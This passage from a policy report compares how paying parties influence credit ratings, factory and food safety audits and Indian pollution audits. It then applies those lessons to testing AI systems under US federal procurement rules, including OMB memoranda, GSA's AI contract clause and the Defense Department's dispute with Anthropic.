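The researchers chose which position each student heard about, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. But students have no career or reputation to protect, so real analysts might resist the pressure better. The experiment also shows that a paying investor may want a harsh rating, just as a company that regrets its contract for an AI model may want a harsh test result.

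### Egan-Jones and the SEC

The problem has arisen in practice. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American rating agencies, found that Egan-Jones had falsely said it didn't know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. Egan-Jones staff knew some clients' positions and on at least three occasions told Sean Egan, the agency's founder and main analyst.

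The SEC also found in that case that Egan-Jones had misstated its experience. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the company claimed in an application to have rated issuers of asset-backed and government securities since 1995, but it had issued no such ratings before it applied. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying the findings and lost its registration in those two classes for at least 18 months.

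The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) concerns pressure from paying customers. In July 2019 a customer that the order calls Client A asked Egan-Jones for a rating of a real estate deal, then threatened to take its business elsewhere when the rating was late. Egan, who headed the ratings group, told a colleague he was worried about losing an important client, and promised the customer a rating that day.

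One member of that afternoon's committee abstained because she lacked information she considered essential. Egan-Jones replaced her and approved a BBB+ within an hour of the first meeting. The customer complained but did not supply the written support that company policy required. Egan had the analyst build a new rating tool, and in August a third committee, with Egan as one of its two voters, raised the grade to A- against the analyst's recommendation. A- is one notch above BBB+, but it lowers an American insurer's capital charge from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent.

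Another customer supplied 13.9 per cent of Egan-Jones's revenue in 2017. SEC rules forbid an agency to rate securities at the request of anyone who provided 10 per cent or more of its revenue the year before, but Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for that customer in early 2018. In a settlement, the company agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty and keep Egan out of its rating decisions, and Egan agreed to pay $300,000, according to *Rate the Conflicts* by the law firm Norris McLaughlin.

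These customers commissioned ratings for particular deals, whereas most of the comparisons assume a subscription business. The commissioned work has grown. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones, with about 25 analysts, issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025, an average of about 128 per analyst. In March 2026 Egan-Jones (2026) said that investors "primarily" pay for its ratings, which leaves room for fees from borrowers. A borrower or lender who commissions the rating of a single deal usually wants the deal to go through, so the agency faces much the same pressure as one that issuers pay.

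The SEC has remained doubtful about Egan-Jones. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt the company from the 10 per cent rule. It also questioned whether Egan-Jones had the "financial and managerial resources to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). On 12 August it declined to restore the two classes of registration that Egan-Jones had lost in 2013, but this did not affect the company's other registrations. Egan-Jones said it expected to be able to address the concerns.

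Similar cases have occurred at issuer-paid agencies, so the sanctions against Egan-Jones don't show that investor payment is worse. In November 2022 the SEC charged S&P with conflict-of-interest violations after sales staff repeatedly tried to pressure analysts who were rating a mortgage-backed security (SEC, 2022). The Egan-Jones sanctions show that a small agency can depend heavily on one customer, even when that customer is not the bond's seller.

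### Payment, skill and size

Almost all the evidence on investor payment comes from one company, Egan-Jones. It is much smaller than S&P, with a few dozen analysts, while S&P issued about half of the 2.11 million ratings in one SEC count. The two agencies also differ in their methods and their access to companies. Egan-Jones could be fast because investors pay it, or because a small firm with a reputation to build has more to gain from being early.

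Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, avoid this problem by comparing how agencies treat different borrowers. Some companies have loans whose interest rate rises when their rating falls. Agencies were less likely and slower to downgrade these companies when the downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. A lack of skill would not explain that difference, so this is some of the clearest recent evidence that who pays affects ratings.

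Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that raters' skill matters too. After the American market for new subprime mortgage bonds collapsed in mid-2007, S&P could win almost no new fees by rating such bonds generously. Yet in July 2008 it still gave investment-grade ratings to 39 of 257 bonds that UBS analysts expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. Lucas concludes that S&P had lost the ability to analyse credit after decades of being able to make money without it.

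S&P had other possible motives besides fees for new subprime bonds. Downgrading these bonds would have meant admitting its earlier errors, and it still had customers for other kinds of rating. Lucas's case is stronger as a warning that removing a bad incentive doesn't create a good analyst. He would require agencies to balance fees from issuers with income from research sold to investors, so that their credit analysis would have to be good enough for investors to buy.

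### Judging an AI tester without defaults

Most of these studies rely on defaults, which are public and mean the same thing for every borrower. AI has no comparable event. An insurer's assistant may mislead a member who never finds out, and a firm that tested it may have measured its accuracy on a list of questions without forecasting anything. By the time a failure comes to light, the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore can't rank AI assessors by how many failures they foresaw, as Qin and Zhou did for rating agencies using defaults.

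Jiang and colleagues' method requires only that two agencies grade the same bond, so it doesn't need data on defaults. A researcher could have one firm paid by developers and another paid by customers test the same version of a model, and check whether the gap between their results grows when the developer is a bigger client of the first firm. As with S&P's switch in 1974, this would detect a difference but not show which result was right. For reliability, experienced claims staff could find out by checking the answers that the two firms graded differently. For a dangerous-capability test, there may be no safe way to find out.

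The bond studies also can't show how much private information an assessor would lose by working for the buyer. An issuer's contract gave the rating agency both a fee and access, while Egan-Jones mostly got neither from issuers. AI testers can get access to a developer's models without taking its money, as METR does. But a tester hired by an insurer might still have to work without private information, as Egan-Jones mostly did.

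Many AI testing firms would find it hard to meet the SEC's limit on revenue from one customer. A firm whose customers all paid the same amount would need at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent of its revenue.

Egan-Jones's effect on S&P may be harder to reproduce in AI testing. Its ratings went to many subscribers, so an investor could see when S&P had rated a bond higher than Egan-Jones had. An insurer that tests an assistant usually keeps the result to itself, so other customers have nothing to compare with the report the developer paid for.

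## Factory, food and pollution audits under different payers

Egan-Jones differs from S&P in size, skill and access as well as in who pays it, which makes the bond evidence hard to interpret. Audits of factories and industrial plants allow closer comparisons. The same auditing firm may work for both kinds of payer, and a second team can check an auditor's pollution report by measuring the plant again a few days later.

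### One auditing firm, two kinds of payer

Brands and retailers that buy goods from factories abroad usually impose a code of conduct on working conditions and send auditors to check that the factories follow it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses the records of one of the world's largest firms that carry out these audits, which asked not to be named. The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. About 70 per cent of the audits took place in China, and many of the factories made clothes. The auditors checked every factory against the same list of possible violations, including child labour, unpaid minimum wages and locked emergency exits.

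Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The estimate compares each factory with itself (supplier fixed effects), so it rests only on factories where the payer changed. It also adjusts for the year, the size of the audit team, the buyer's home country, whether the factory had notice and how many audits it had already had.

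Without these adjustments the difference disappears. The raw correlation between supplier payment and recorded violations is 0.02, whereas leniency would produce a negative correlation. Supplier-paid audits were more common in poorer countries, where auditors recorded more violations, and this probably hides the gap in the simple averages. The 8 per cent difference therefore depends on the statistical model, although it stayed between about 6 and 9 per cent when Short and colleagues left out various groups of audits.

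The comparison also depends on why the payer changed. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay. If they paid for audits themselves when they had heard something worrying about a factory, buyer-paid audits would find more violations even if no auditor was lenient. Staff at the auditing firm told Short and colleagues that buyers didn't base the decision on a factory's attitude or record of violations. That is reassuring, but it is the firm's account of its customers' reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden differences.

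The study's five hypotheses concerned the auditors' familiarity with the factory, their experience, their training, and the number of men and women on the team. It included the payer only as a control variable, because earlier research suggested an effect. Most of its checks for hidden bias therefore examine how the firm assigned its auditors, and none examines how buyers decided who would pay.

Several of these other factors mattered about as much as payment. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, and mixed-gender teams recorded 7 per cent more than all-male teams. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so four courses would roughly make up for the difference between the two payers. *Monitoring the Monitors*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, presents the payment result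 as support for the argument that organisations shouldn't pay their own auditors. The result does support that argument, but on these figures an insurer that hires a testing firm should ask who will do the work as well as who is paying.

The suppliers in these records also had less control over their audits than a developer that commissions its own test. The buyer usually chose which factories to audit, and the same firm did the work whoever paid, so a supplier couldn't lower the count by finding an easier auditor. Factories may have chosen the auditor in 751 audits that followed an outside certification scheme. Without those audits the gap falls to about 6 per cent. The change is within the margin of error, but its direction is consistent with choosing the auditor adding to the bias. When a supplier both picks and pays its assessor, the count might well be lower by more than 8 per cent.

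The researchers had no independent count of violations, so they can't say how many the buyer-paid audits missed, but it may have been many. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected working-conditions standard, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits.

### Peanuts that passed

Food makers also ask their suppliers for audits, and the best-known failure seems at first to be a simple argument against having the seller pay. In late 2008 and early 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut paste and peanut butter to other food companies, caused nearly 700 known illnesses and at least nine deaths. Kellogg, which used the paste in crackers, recalled more than seven million cases at a cost of $65 million to $70 million, according to Supermarket News.

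Kellogg required the supplier to have its plant in Blakely, Georgia, audited every year. The supplier paid for the audits, a Kellogg spokeswoman said in a report quoted by Perishable Pundit, an online column on the food trade. AIB International, formerly the American Institute of Baking, audited the plant and rated it "superior" in both 2007 and 2008.

Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a law firm's copy of a New York Times investigation, describes the March 2008 audit of a peanut plant. The plant knew the auditor was coming, and he had less than a day to inspect it, though it processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He asked for more time, but the company agreed to pay for it only in future audits. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but didn't ask to see the results for salmonella. Company records later showed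 positive tests going back to June 2007. The auditor had won the plant's business by contacting its managers the year before.

AIB's president told *Food Engineering* that the auditor had 30 years of experience in the food industry and knew the peanut business well. But after the outbreak, the auditor wrote to a food safety expert that he had never thought the bacteria could survive in something like peanut butter, so he seems to have been unaware of the most important hazard.

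Nestlé sent its own staff to inspect the Peanut Corporation's plant in Blakely in 2002. They found no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, areas where raw and finished products could contaminate each other, rodent droppings, and live and dead insects. In 2006 they found similar problems at the company's plant in Plainview, Texas. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé rejected the company as a supplier. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the hearing, pointed out that auditors reached completely different conclusions when the Peanut Corporation wasn't paying them.

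The comparison between Nestlé's and AIB's audits doesn't establish that the payer made the difference. Nestlé inspected Blakely six years before AIB's 2008 audit, and a plant can change a lot in that time. At Plainview, which AIB also rated "superior" in 2008, the gap was two years. The audits also differed in depth. Nestlé told the committee that its visits lasted a full day and cost about $1,800, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, while AIB's standard audit cost about $1,000 and its most thorough one $20,000 to $30,000. Nestlé's staff were also deciding whether their own employer should buy, and would have faced the consequences of a bad decision. Their better result could have come from the payer, the extra hours, the auditors' knowledge or the state of the plant at the time.

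Congress also chose the example in hindsight, by looking for a customer that had turned the company down. Kellogg had relied on checks that it paid for itself too, and they missed the problem. Its chief executive testified that it tested ingredients in-house and made its own assessments of high-risk ones, as well as reading suppliers' audits.

### The other favourable audit

AIB defended itself by saying that another auditor had reached a similar result. Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) sets out a timeline from AIB's president, in which NSF Cook & Thurber audited Blakely a month after AIB and gave it 91 points out of 100, compared with AIB's 910 out of 1,000. Both firms noted mould and maintenance problems, a risk of cross-contamination, and a lack of leadership in quality assurance.

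These two audits are the most useful pair in the case for comparing payers, because they covered the same plant only a few weeks apart. The Peanut Corporation apparently did not pay for the second. The New York Times identified the client as the insurer American International Group (AIG). According to the Peanut Corporation's lawyers, AIG later sold the company insurance against the cost of recalling its products. NSF declined to name its client, and AIG would neither confirm nor deny the report, so the identification depends on the newspaper's reporting.

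| Audit | Payer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé staff, Blakely, 2002 | Nestlé | Rejected as a supplier after the two visits |
| Nestlé staff, Plainview, 2006 | Nestlé | Rejected as a supplier after the two visits |
| AIB, Blakely, March 2008 | Peanut Corporation | 910 out of 1,000, "superior" |
| NSF Cook & Thurber, Blakely, April 2008 | AIG, according to the New York Times | 91 out of 100, with 21 faults |
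| Georgia state inspectors, Blakely, June and October 2008 | Government | Minor problems |

An insurer that covers the cost of a recall has about as strong a reason to want the truth as any customer. If the newspaper is right, such an insurer got nearly the same audit score as the seller did. The state inspectors, who worked for neither side, also found little wrong.

NSF seems to have been somewhat more careful. It told Supermarket News that a score of 91 put the plant in the bottom quarter of its audits that year, so a reader who knew NSF's scale would have taken the score as a warning. It also asked for the plant's salmonella results, which AIB had not done. The company didn't show NSF any positive results, and the Food and Drug Administration obtained those only in January 2009, by invoking a federal bioterrorism law. Paying for the audit gave AIG no power to make the company hand over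 its records.

A former manager told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the plant was thoroughly cleaned only before the annual AIB inspections and was a mess again within weeks. Marler's *Somethings Smelly in Blakely Georgia* reproduces a press statement in which the company calls both 2008 audits unannounced, but AIB defended advance notice as common practice in the industry. AIB's president also disputed evidence from the hearing, an email in which the auditor called the plant manager a "lucky guy" for having him. Stupak said the audit in question had ended in a "superior" rating. AIB said the email was about scheduling an audit for early 2009, which never took place because the company had gone out of business.

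Kellogg could have learned more from the reports it had. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, pointed out that an earlier outside audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, the steps in production at which a food company kills or keeps out germs. Calomiris and Mason would predict that buyers who mainly need a certificate would not use such a finding.

### The Gujarat experiment

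In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996, done by an outside firm that the plant chooses and pays. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that files a false report can lose its certificate.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and applied the new system to them in 2009 and 2010. Because the choice was random, who paid could not depend on how bad a plant was, as it might have in the factory data.

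At the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, per audit from a pool of money raised for the study. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by those repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

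Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants, which were still under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that they might. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors placed 73 per cent of these plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' results.

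The new system cut those false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors at the selected plants still put 39 per cent of soot and dust readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the improvement in reporting remained, so better auditors didn't cause it. Firms that understated pollution for plants that paid them reported higher figures for plants that didn't. Comparisons between S&P and Egan-Jones can't separate the effect of payment from that of skill as clearly.

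About six months after the last audits, average emissions at the selected plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extreme readings contributed to the result, and capping the highest values reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

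Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

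The trial tested audits that the seller didn't pay for, but the buyer didn't pay for them either. The regulator uses the reports, but it neither paid for them nor chose the auditors. The arrangement is closer to the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI than to testing paid for by buyers. Buyers paid for 44 per cent of the factory audits whose payer is known, so Duflo and colleagues went too far when they wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. Their claim is a fair description of pollution control, though.

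### Eight per cent and eighty per cent

In the factories, auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier paid, but the true number of violations is unknown. In Gujarat, false passes, measured against a check on the true level of pollution, fell by 80 per cent. Because the two figures measure different things, they do not show that payment caused the 80 per cent fall or that the factory figure underestimates its effect.

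The factory audits come closer to isolating the effect of who pays, because the auditing firm was the same and the buyer kept much of its control whoever paid. The remaining difference is modest, and part of it may reflect buyers' reasons for choosing to pay. The Gujarat result is larger and better evidence of cause and effect, but it measures the whole package of changes, because the sample was too small to test each part separately.

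Some of the evidence suggests that checking auditors' readings accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy. Auditors' reported readings were already higher at the selected plants in the first year, before accuracy affected anyone's pay, and rose sharply again when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at the ordinary plants, where the plant still chose and paid them, presumably because they realised that somebody might check there too. Duflo and colleagues treat both findings as tentative because neither comes from the random assignment.

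The parts of the reform also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. Neither measure would help if the fee didn't cover the work. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole reform, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

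An insurer that pays for a test of its assistant has changed who pays, but it may still have accepted the lowest bid, let the manager who bought the assistant choose the testing firm, and never checked the firm's work. Repeating some of the work would be fairly cheap. If the firm put 500 coverage questions to the assistant, a second firm could ask 100 of them again and have different claims staff mark the answers. The first firm should know in advance that some questions will be repeated, but not which ones. In Gujarat, the colleges usually did their repeat checks about ten days after the auditor's visit. The insurer would need the supplier to keep the same version of the model running for that long, and would have to allow for the model giving different answers to the same question. Otherwise it could blame an honest tester for differences that came from the model.

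## What government purchasing rules let the buyer test

NSF's auditors wanted the peanut plant's positive salmonella results but could not force the company to produce them. A government that buys software for dozens of departments has more leverage, because it writes the contract and a seller who refuses the terms loses a very large customer. Its purchasing rules are therefore good evidence of what a powerful buyer wants to know about an AI system.

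The United States has the most detailed rules of this kind. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets policy for federal agencies through numbered memoranda. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products, including software.

### Testing before use

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Neither covers national security systems. M-25-21 has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An assistant that decides who qualifies for a disability benefit would count. The agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and write an impact assessment.

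Agencies often can't see a vendor's model or source code. When they can't, M-25-21 lets them send queries to the service and judge the replies, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The second method gives the vendor more control over the test. If a benefits agency sent a vendor 300 old cases, the vendor could run them on a better-configured version than the one the agency's staff will use.

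M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents, but this means an agency's own work, such as using AI to help manage a laboratory's stock of pathogens. The memorandum doesn't require any dangerous-capability test, such as a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

M-25-22 applies the same approach to purchasing. It says agencies should test competing products where practicable before choosing one, and their contracts should let them keep evaluating the product's performance and risks. Like M-25-21, it doesn't name any dangerous capabilities. It also tries to prevent vendor lock-in, which matters for testing because an agency that can't move its data to another supplier can do little about a bad test result.

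### The "unbiased AI" requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also directed that contracts make the vendor pay for taking a system out of service if an agency ends the contract because the vendor violated the principles and failed to correct the problem.

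OMB implemented the order on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), the truth-seeking principle includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

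An agency can test the first principle much as the insurer tests its assistant, by asking questions with known answers. Neutrality is harder to test. An agency could have a model write one essay for a tax proposal and one against it, then ask reviewers to compare them. But the reviewers would first have to agree on what a balanced pair looks like, and they might disagree along party lines.

Under M-26-04, agencies rely mainly on the seller's documents. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists the minimum that agencies must request: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The card summarises the model's training, the risks the seller identified and the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Agencies may request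 more. This is mostly what this report calls buyer-required, seller-paid testing, and the seller has usually already run the tests for its own reasons.

Neither principle covers dangerous capabilities. A card might still mention them under identified risks, since some developers publish results of biological or cyber tests. The developer would decide whether to include that information for the buyer.

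### Three versions of one clause

GSA went further than OMB and gave the government a contractual right to run its own tests. The right is in clause 552.239-7001, which GSA published in March 2026, revised in June and issued in final form on 28 September.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It banned foreign AI systems and components outright and made contractors responsible for any company whose model they used. On 17 June, GSA announced a revision in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that covered only LLMs and the government data they process. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the revision's duties still applied to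 developers and service providers who had no contract with the government.

Sellers objected to much of it. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, called on GSA to withdraw the rule. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) objected to the "unbiased AI" duties, among others. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the clause substantially.

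| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | All purchases of AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes government data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Standard for answers | Commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Truthfulness and neutrality as detailed duties | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
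| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that GSA's buyers may use a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date, which for this clause was 19 October 2026. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation after public comment. Buyers can add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", so the government would have to give the contractor something in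 return.

### When the final clause applies

The GSA's AI contract clause applies only when the government is buying a product in which LLM functionality is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems (which carry out tasks with some independence) and LLM-enabled document tools among the products covered.

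If a benefits agency buys an assistant that answers claimants' questions from their files, the clause applies because the agency is paying for what the LLM does and the files pass through it. If a consulting firm uses a chatbot in its own office while writing a report for the agency, the clause normally doesn't apply, even if some government data passes through the chatbot. It also doesn't apply to an accounting package in which an LLM is a minor extra. In the last two cases, the clause is automatically removed from the contract, though Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contracting officer can specify otherwise.

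These limits make sense for the clause's stated purpose of protecting data. They also mean that GSA's right to test applies only to products that agencies buy, so it would not cover a model that thousands of contractors use in their own offices but no agency buys.

### What the government may test

The final clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the LLM for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors ...", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In this simplest form of buyer-paid testing, the government chooses the questions and marks the answers itself, so the seller can't pick a lenient assessor or publish only its best result.

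The March draft described such tests in more detail. The government could test the system "at any time using its own benchmarks", as deployed and configured for government users, and the contractor would have to supply tools to run those benchmarks automatically. The tests would therefore cover the finished product, including any mistakes the integrator had made. Once the government had written the questions, it could repeat them every week with little effort and notice when the answers changed.

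GSA also planned to keep its benchmarks secret, which prevents a contractor from tuning its system to the test questions without improving its other answers. But a contractor that can't see the questions can't show that one was badly written or that the expected answer was wrong. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report a compromise in the June text, under which the government could still test without warning but would have to disclose its benchmarks if it took adverse action. That seems sensible, although the government would need new questions after each disclosure.

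The same arrangement could ease the free-riding problem. GSA buys for many agencies, so one set of general accuracy questions could serve them all without anyone having to organise a pool. Each agency would still need its own questions about its documents. Buyers outside government would gain little, because the March draft let GSA share results with the contractor but did not require it to publish them. A bank considering the same product would have to run its own test.

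The term closest to dangerous capabilities in the final clause's testing right is "safety," which the published wording does not define. An assessor could read it as covering advice on self-harm, instructions for making explosives, or both. The phrase about other factors would also let the government test for help with cyberattacks. The clause permits GSA to run such tests but does not require GSA or the contractor to do so.

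Even a determined tester would learn only part of the answer this way, because the product's safeguards would stay in place. The March draft didn't entitle the buyer to a "helpful-only" version like the one OpenAI gave its biology experts, and a right to assess a product in use wouldn't normally include one.

GSA dropped the "unbiased AI principles" as a standard for the model's answers, but the contractor must still supply related documents and testing methods on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the model's maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought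 the final version left officials some room to coerce vendors, though much less than the drafts had.

Their concern shows a weakness of buyer-pays that the bond market also had. Some of Egan-Jones's clients wanted a particular grade, and a government may want a particular answer. An official who controls the benchmark, keeps it secret and can suspend the product has as much influence as critics fear a seller would have. The final clause adds to that influence by letting the government suspend the LLM without an unresolved performance problem. Anex-Ries nevertheless welcomed the stronger suspension power because AI tools can behave unexpectedly and an agency may need to stop one quickly.

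### Notice of changes and incidents

Test results become less useful once the developer changes the model, so the usefulness of the government's testing depends partly on the notice provisions. Most of the deadlines below come from Legal 500, and the seven-day rule comes from FedScoop.

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days before |
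| Model provider announces that it will retire a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

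If the developer tells the integrator that it will retire the model behind the benefits assistant, the integrator has a week to tell the agency and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. The agency can then test the new model on its old questions before claimants start relying on it. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to run the two models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That overlap would let the agency see whether a drop in accuracy came from the model or from new questions.

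The seven-day notice is the provision closest to the developer's own safety work. If a developer loosened its guardrails, the agency should hear about it, but the integrator may not know of the change. Legal 500 notes that a contractor building on another company's model may depend on the developer for news of changes and incidents, but remains responsible to the government. The contractor therefore needs matching terms in its own contract with the developer, which a small integrator may find hard to get from a company with thousands of other customers.

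The 72-hour deadline for reporting a violation starts only when the contractor actually knows about it, which gives an advantage to contractors that don't look very hard. The government's own tests would reduce that advantage, because both sides would learn from a failed benchmark that something may be wrong.

Contractors must keep logs and other evidence of a security incident for 90 days. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, describes a related duty to provide "commercially reasonable" means of human oversight and tracing. If a system searches documents or takes several steps before answering, the government must be able to see a summary of its recorded steps. An official investigating a wrong benefits decision could then see which document the assistant retrieved. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

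### Who bears the cost

The government writes and runs its own assessments, so it pays for the staff and the questions. The contractor pays for documentation, notices, logs, checks on its subcontractors, and exporting and deleting government data when the contract ends. It will probably pass some of these costs on to the government through higher prices.

The three versions differ most on decommissioning. Suppose an agency places a $2 million order for the benefits assistant, later ends the contract for cause, and spends $700,000 taking the system out of service. Under the March draft, the contractor could owe the full $700,000 if the costs were reasonable and the cause was failure to meet the "unbiased AI principles". The final clause caps the contractor's liability at $500,000, a quarter of the order, and the government pays the remaining $200,000.

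The cap makes selling to the government less risky for a small firm. It also gives the government a reason to test early, because an agency that finds a serious fault after moving all its claims work to the assistant may face costs far above the cap. If it finds the fault in a trial, it has little to decommission.

Responsibility for subcontractors has also narrowed. In the final version, a contractor must pass its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, a principle that Nvidia, the chip company, had argued for during the summer. The contractor must use its best efforts to check those subcontractors, but may rely on their own attestations and on existing audits or certificates. This brings seller-paid assessments back into a clause that otherwise gives the buyer its own tests, because a contractor could meet its duty to check a hosting company by collecting a report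 that the hosting company had commissioned.

### "Any lawful Government purpose"

Under the rules so far, government buyers have asked for more information, while parts of the US government were also asking in the same period for fewer limits on what models would do.

The March draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or the model provider's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The clause also overrode any conflicting policy of the seller. A developer's ban on using its model for, say, certain kinds of surveillance would not have bound an agency that bought the model through GSA, as long as the surveillance was legal.

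This fit poorly with M-26-04, which required agencies to collect each vendor's acceptable use policy, because an agency could then have ignored the policy it collected.

A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already raised the same issue. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says the department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

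The department argued that the law already governs surveillance and the use of force, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. It also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. The ultimatum was therefore a matter of principle for the department, which was asking for a freedom it said it did not intend to use. Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that AI can combine legally obtained data into a kind of surveillance that existing law didn't foresee.

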